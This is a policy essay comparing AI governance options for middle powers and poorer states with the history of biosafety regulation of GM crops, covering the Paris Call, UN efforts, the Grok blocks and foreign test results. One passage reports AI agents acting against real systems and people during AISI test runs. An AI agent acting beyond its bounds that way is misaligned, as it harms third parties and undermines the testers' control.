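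On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting at which some governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The full text, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains commitments that would help states with little expertise. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of model tests in a standard format in a shared public repository. Developers promise to be able to shut down the models they control, including during training. Policymakers recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

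The wording is loose, however. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with warnings about serious incidents. The version in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) stresses the urgency of "tangible and immediate results", but it sets no deadline for them and no common limit on risk beyond which a developer must stop. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

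Published lists of the signatories differ. The Dutch government lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably the better guide to the countries because the Dutch government is a signatory.

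The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, so the US government was at least willing to listen. Anthropic and OpenAI are two of the most important developers, but their promises are not legally binding, and a competitor that made no promises could gain from any delay they accepted.

### The United Nations route

The United Nations gives small countries more equal standing than a meeting hosted by Macron. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July, gives every country a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said the UN's scientific panel gives them all the same evidence. He wanted countries to use both to agree on common baselines for frontier systems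 and common ways to check their risks. He also argued that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines.

The day before, in Barbados, Guterres had called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

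He was speaking at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where participants' requests reflected the concerns of poorer states. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that they wanted stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in the Global South, and regional pools of AI chips for countries to share. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

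These requests have slightly different aims. Shared chips would help local researchers test models but would not restrain a developer in California. Governments may also find it easier to agree on money for computing than on limits for companies, since few of them would have to give anything up.

A year is very little time for a global agreement. The Cartagena Protocol took three and a half years to negotiate and more than another three and a half to come into force. A non-binding framework could be faster, but it would still need the two countries where developers work to join. In September, President Donald Trump brought technology executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Chatham House researchers, whose work Schwab and colleagues summarise, expect meaningful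 coordination only after a cross-border crisis, and only through existing institutions. If they are right, the talks could still give governments a draft to use when the political mood changes.

### What Leicht's argument leaves open

The best answer to Leicht is to accept most of what he says about coercion but distinguish between stopping a model and getting information about it. A government that wants to protect its banks needs to know what new models can do, what has already gone wrong and whom to call at the developer. Protecting banks is the kind of national interest that Leicht wants middle powers to pursue, so advocates who ask for this information shouldn't lose credibility at home.

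Such requests also burden developers less than limits on what they may build. Leicht questions how much the European rules add, since California already has a law on "critical safety incidents" at frontier developers. But a report to California officials doesn't help, for example, a power company in Accra unless someone passes it on.

Later events have also weakened his point about credibility. By the end of 2026, prime ministers and presidents were themselves asking for mandatory tests, and two leading American developers had made at least some promises in return. The United States did not sign, which fits his prediction, but it has not visibly punished the countries that did.

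This answer doesn't work as a defence of the plan by Conjecture and ControlAI. If the main danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, an early warning may be of little use to anyone, and only an agreement to stop would help. Information is much more useful if the more likely dangers are cyberattacks, faulty systems and sudden cutoffs. Much of the disagreement about middle powers is therefore about which of these dangers is more likely.

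### Large markets and small states

The influence a state has on developers depends on what it can withhold from them.

| State | What it has | Why that may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| India | Many users and programmers, sites for data centres, a record of leading developing countries in negotiations | Developers can train elsewhere |
| Brazil | A large market and early work on AI law | Developers can meet its rules with separate paperwork |
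| Member of the European Union | A share in a market that companies want to keep and, for the Netherlands, the machines that print chips | American pressure |
| Small low-income state alone | A vote, a signature and its own purchases | Developers lose little by leaving |
| Small low-income states together | Many votes and a common text | Governments must first agree with each other |

Among developing countries, India has the most potential to influence AI developers. In one count that Abungu and colleagues cite, its programmers contributed about 24% of the AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 14% from the United States. Developers want these programmers as customers and employees. India could ask for test results or a local safety team in return for sites and electricity, though it would be competing with other countries for the investment.

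A European state can do more through the EU than alone, as the Dutch found when they faced US pressure over ASML. Brazil doesn't belong to a comparable bloc with its own AI regulator. It might have more success with developers if it copied EU obligations closely, so that they could reuse documents they had already written.

A small low-income state can't credibly threaten a developer, but it can take part in international diplomacy on AI. Sierra Leone, on the Dutch list, signed the same text as Japan and OpenAI, and Barbados, which is much richer but has fewer than 300,000 people, hosted a summit that the head of the United Nations attended. The benefits of such diplomacy may be modest, since a non-signatory such as Liberia could read the published test results as easily as Sierra Leone. But a signatory has a better claim to take part when governments design the system for sharing confidential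 warnings.

States that act together gain much more voting power than market power. Africa's 54 states have more than a quarter of the votes in the UN General Assembly, but their combined economy is only about a seventh the size of the European Union's. A threat to exclude a developer from African markets would therefore be weak even if every government joined. A common negotiating position could be stronger, as it was in the biosafety talks.

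That depends on joining negotiations early. Schwab and colleagues note that 11 countries from outside the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI. None was African. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final. If governments take Guterres's deadline seriously, they will write much of the new framework before November 2027, and African states that wait for a finished draft will have little chance to change it.

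## Differences between regulating imported crops and imported AI

The biosafety record can guide AI policy only where crops and AI pose similar problems for governments. The two differ in how they cross borders, how fast they change, where their harm begins and how well scientists understand them. Most of these differences make AI harder to regulate, though a few make it easier.

### Control at the border

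Seed is a physical object, so customs officers can hold a shipment while a laboratory tests a sample for genetically modified material, and even very small traces can matter. *Coexistence of genetically modified seed production and organic farming in Chile* describes how a supplier in Germany withdrew a batch of Chilean maize seed in 2013 after reports that it probably contained less than 0.1% modified material. Chile's authorities dismissed the claim because Germany had never formally notified them. Customs officers have no comparable test for AI. A Kenyan company that uses a foreign accounting program may not know which AI model the program uses, and the supplier can change the model overnight.

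Seed also gets past regulators. Herring (2007) found in *Stealth seeds* that insect-resistant cotton in India and weedkiller-tolerant soybeans in Brazil spread quickly among farmers who saved, cross-bred and sold the seed outside official control. Some African states could not have tested a shipment, as Ghana's unopened laboratory equipment showed. But seed takes a season to multiply and inspectors can test plants in the field, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model can copy it within hours and run it where no inspector will look.

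Governments can still block a particular online service. In January 2026, people were using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised fake images of real people, including children. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia followed within a day, making them the first countries to act (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. All three governments relied on existing laws and on their experience of blocking pornography and gambling sites (Trajano, 2026, *Grok*).

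Days after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, people there could still reach it by changing how their devices looked up web addresses, or by using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country (eWeek, *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban*, 2026). The blocks still seem to have given the governments some leverage. They restored access after X, the social network that carries Grok, agreed to safety measures (ContentAsia, *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block*, 2026). Indonesia also obtained written guarantees (Carmona, *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment*, 2026). British officials were investigating Grok at the same time, so the blocks may not have been the main reason for these promises. A country with a much smaller market than Indonesia's might have obtained less.

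Stricter blocking quickly leads to intrusive surveillance or economic losses. Jones (2026), in *Lawmakers Can't Ban VPNs No Matter How Hard They Try*, argues that closing the workarounds would require more surveillance than most liberal democracies would accept. Iran went much further in 2026 with a nationwide shutdown, which Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) calls the longest the organisation's survey has recorded. Uganda shut down the internet for almost five days around its January 2026 election. Although core banking and health systems were exempt, the shutdown halted up to 40% of daily digital transactions, according to CIPESA's *Assessing the Impact of the 2026 Internet Shutdown on Uganda's Digital Economy* (2026). The estimated loss of $16 million excludes the effects of later restrictions on mobile money.

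| What a state blocks | How | Main cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One app or website | Orders to internet companies | People lose its lawful uses too | Users with a VPN |
| AI in banks, hospitals and ministries | Licences and purchasing rules | These bodies lose the service | Staff with personal accounts, models inside other software |
| VPNs | Identity checks, network surveillance, control of devices | Privacy and free expression | Probably some skilled users |
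| The whole internet | A shutdown | About $16 million in Uganda's case | Models people have already downloaded |

Governments can withdraw an online AI service more easily than a crop. Kenya's judges stopped genetically modified maize partly because nobody can easily withdraw a crop once it has crossed with other varieties. Indonesia suspended Grok and restored it within weeks, so a mistaken block would have done little lasting harm. Open-weight models are more like the maize, since nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

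### Four models in seven weeks

Countries took 28 to 30 months on average to draft a biosafety framework. Google released four AI models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that rate, which may not last, it would release about 70 models while a country drafted one framework. Writing a law takes longer than judging a product, but Google would still release about 22 models in the 270 days that the Cartagena Protocol allows for one decision. South Africa, which has Africa's most experienced regulator, has approved only about one genetically modified plant event a year since 1997.

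Some releases change very little. Gemini 4 Neon, the last of the four, scored only one point higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's index for comparing models. But Neon's results varied with its settings. On one benchmark, it scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at the next setting up.

Biosafety regulators approve a specific insertion of genes in a crop, called an event, which is the same in every field. An AI product combines a model with settings, tools and safeguards, and the supplier can change any of them without sending anything across a border. If a ministry approved one combination, its hospitals might be using another by the time the decision was officially published. Governments therefore cannot copy the product-by-product approval used in biosafety and need other ways to reach a decision.

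### Rules for uses and powers over incidents

A rule about how people use AI can outlast many models. A health ministry could require any tool that recommends drug doses to pass a test in local languages and to let a nurse override it. The rule would apply whichever model the supplier chose, and the supplier would repeat the test after each change. Neon cost $6.44 a task in Artificial Analysis's tests, so a test of 200 similarly difficult tasks would cost about $1,300. Paying people to write the questions and check the answers would probably cost more.

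AI is also easier to regulate than crops because existing regulators can often make such rules. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies governing general-purpose AI in the 20 jurisdictions they studied had mandates older than the technology. A central bank, for example, can usually set conditions for AI in banks under its existing powers. For crops, Ugandan scientists have waited more than a decade for a biosafety law.

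Rules of this kind do not reach a criminal or a teenager using a chatbot at home. For these cases, a state needs standing powers to act after an incident, for example by suspending a service or ordering every clinic to stop using a tool. Indonesia could block Grok quickly because its officials did not first have to decide whether the whole product was safe.

Among the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues examined, those on what people do with an AI system outnumbered those on what a system can do by nearly four to one, so regulators usually have to wait until somebody has been hurt before they can act. Schwab and colleagues also found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report. If a tool gave one wrong dose in each of fifty clinics, every clinic might treat its own case as minor. Waiting for an incident may be tolerable with fake images, but it is a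 poor way to deal with a possible catastrophe.

### Relying on foreign test results

Small medicine regulators often use other countries' work. The World Health Organization runs a procedure for this, described in its *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medicines and vaccines approved by Stringent Regulatory Authorities*. A national regulator receives a recognised foreign regulator's full assessment of a medicine, along with reports on the factories. It checks that the product is the same and then makes its own decision. Between 2015 and mid-2021, the procedure led to 59 approvals of 16 medicines in 23 countries. Participating regulators reported that it cut their approval times by about 40%.

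The same approach could work for parts of AI testing. A model's ability to write attack software is the same in Accra as in London, so Ghana could accept a British test of that ability. Ghana's specialists could then focus on what foreign testers leave out, such as the quality of medical advice in Twi or how power cuts affect a clinic's use of AI. Safeguards also need testing in local languages.

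However, AI lacks most of what makes the medicine procedure work. A medicine regulator can refuse to approve a drug until the manufacturer supplies the data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that AI developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and have considerable power over the terms. It adds that laws restricting the transfer of data abroad can prevent foreign auditors from examining a system remotely. Testers may also have examined a version with its safeguards off rather than the version a hospital would buy.

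Test results are also hard to compare. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the lack of standard methods makes safety evidence difficult to verify or reproduce. The World Internet Conference warns that different benchmarks can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it graded had relatively stable arrangements for recognising each other's certificates and enforcing decisions across borders. The Paris Call's signatories have promised a shared repository of results in a standard format, which would help if they build it.

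A poor ministry may find the least foreign evidence about the models it can best afford. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to get outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed by January 2026. Independent testers can at least download Chinese open-weight models and examine them without the companies' permission.

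African governments would not have to harmonise their laws before using foreign results. This is an advantage because *The African continent should consider a harmonized consultative and collaborative effort* describes their rules on genetically modified products as still very diverse. Regulators in Ghana and Kenya could read the same report and reach different decisions. Each country would still need someone able to tell what the report had left out, and someone abroad to send it. In the Clearing-House's early years, biosafety regulators seldom had such reports from each other because few countries posted risk assessments there.

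For now, a foreign test is more useful as a reason to delay or restrict a model than to accept one. If British testers find that a model can break into a well-defended network, that finding applies everywhere, but a model in which they find no problem may still show faults in another language or in a hospital with different working conditions.

### Where the harm begins

Zambia refused whole maize in 2002 to keep genetically modified plants out of its fields. Pollen and smuggled grain can cross a border, but most of the danger from a crop comes from what people plant and eat inside the country, so a government that refuses the crop mainly protects its own population. Refusing an AI service gives much less protection, because a criminal abroad can still use the same model to attack Zambian banks.

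Accidents can also begin abroad, as they did when AI agents acted against real systems and people during AISI's tests. Schwab and colleagues report that AISI recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs, and that two developers disclosed similar accidents in July 2026. Such an accident could harm a company that hasn't bought the model or even heard of it.

Refusing an AI product still protects a country's hospitals from a faulty tool and prevents dependence on a service that another government can cut off. But it can leave the country more exposed to foreign attackers, because its own security teams lose a tool that the attackers keep. The right to refuse imports, which developing countries worked hard to secure in the Cartagena talks, is therefore worth much less for AI than for crops. A government with doubts about a crop could refuse it and wait at little expense, unless its people were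 hungry, whereas one with doubts about an AI product has to pay for patches, backups and disease surveillance whether or not it accepts the product.

### How much is known about the risk

South African farmers have grown genetically modified crops since 1997. *Regulatory provisions for post-release monitoring of genetically modified organisms in Africa* lists insect resistance, herbicide tolerance and, most recently, drought tolerance among the traits approved there. People in several countries have eaten approved crops for nearly thirty years without known harm to their health. Problems such as resistant stem borers did appear, but growers could reduce them by following the planting rules. An approved modification also stays the same, so each harvest adds evidence about the same product.

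Regulators have much less time to gather evidence on a frontier model than on a crop. Developers often replace a model within months, and the old model's good safety record is weak evidence about a more capable successor, as AISI's cyber tests of successive OpenAI models showed. Caution that looks excessive for a crop with decades of safe use may therefore be reasonable for a newly released model.

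AI systems become more capable every few months while scientists are studying them, which genetically modified maize did not. Critics of AI regulation could still argue that today's fears about AI will look as exaggerated in twenty years as early fears about these crops do now, and they may be right about some of them. Limited evidence also does not show that the danger is large, and delaying a useful diagnostic tool could lead to deaths in a clinic with no doctor.

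Governments such as Kenya's let temporary refusals of imported crops last for years, a mistake they can avoid with AI. A restriction on an AI service could lapse after six months unless officials published reasons for renewing it.

### A treaty with a fund

The Cartagena Protocol has a designated financial mechanism, the Global Environment Facility, according to the GEF Evaluation Office. But the UN and Paris efforts on AI have produced only proposals and voluntary promises, with no binding worldwide agreement and no fund to help poor states carry one out. African governments depend instead on foundations, aid agencies and companies, any of which can change its priorities. The Brookings essay on open models suggests that African countries could negotiate for access to AI models in international agreements. This access might help them with testing as much as a grant would.

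The lack of a treaty does give governments more freedom. The Protocol imposed duties on many countries before they could carry them out, whereas a country starting on AI can begin with one sector and one regulator. Chowdhury and Das describe how Bangladesh chose to do far more, although no treaty required it. Its 2026 policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments, a national language model and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. Meanwhile, the country's major government databases cannot exchange information.

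### The case against the comparison

One could conclude from these differences that crops are the wrong field to learn from. Regulatory paralysis mattered in Uganda because the government's decision would have settled whether farmers could lawfully plant a genetically modified banana. An AI regulator in Kampala could decide every case promptly and still not reduce most of the catastrophic risk, because neither developers in California nor attackers abroad need its permission. On this view, the comparison could lead poor states to spend scarce money on a licensing office when security teams and hospitals would protect people better. It could also lead people who remember the crop dispute mainly as a case of exaggerated fear to dismiss warnings about AI too easily. Cyberattacks and epidemics might be better fields to study, because they too can harm a country without its government's consent.

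The case for comparing them is that institutions fail in similar ways whatever they regulate. Ghana's biosafety authority began with nearly all its staff on loan from other bodies. Chowdhury and Das expect Bangladesh's new data authority to start with about a dozen officials from an existing government division, most of them without a background in machine learning. A computer security team would face the same difficulties. It would need a budget after donor funding ended and the authority to make a bank disconnect a vulnerable system.

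Indonesia's experience supports this reply. Its 2020 AI strategy called for an ethics council, but Chowdhury and Das found that the council still did not exist in April 2026. The communications ministry, however, already had legal powers and experience using them, and it blocked Grok before almost any other government did. Similarly, Nigeria's biosafety agency had the power to make a final decision, while Uganda's science council did not. Grok was an easy case, though, because its images were plainly harmful and officials did not have to settle a scientific dispute.

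The objection is correct about what a state can control, and it rules out using the crop record to decide which AI systems to allow or how much to fear them. The reply is more convincing about staff, money and authority. Biosafety is especially useful on those questions because evaluators followed the same kinds of projects for many years in countries with very different results. That record can help a government design an office to license AI models or a computer emergency team, but not decide which of the two to set up.
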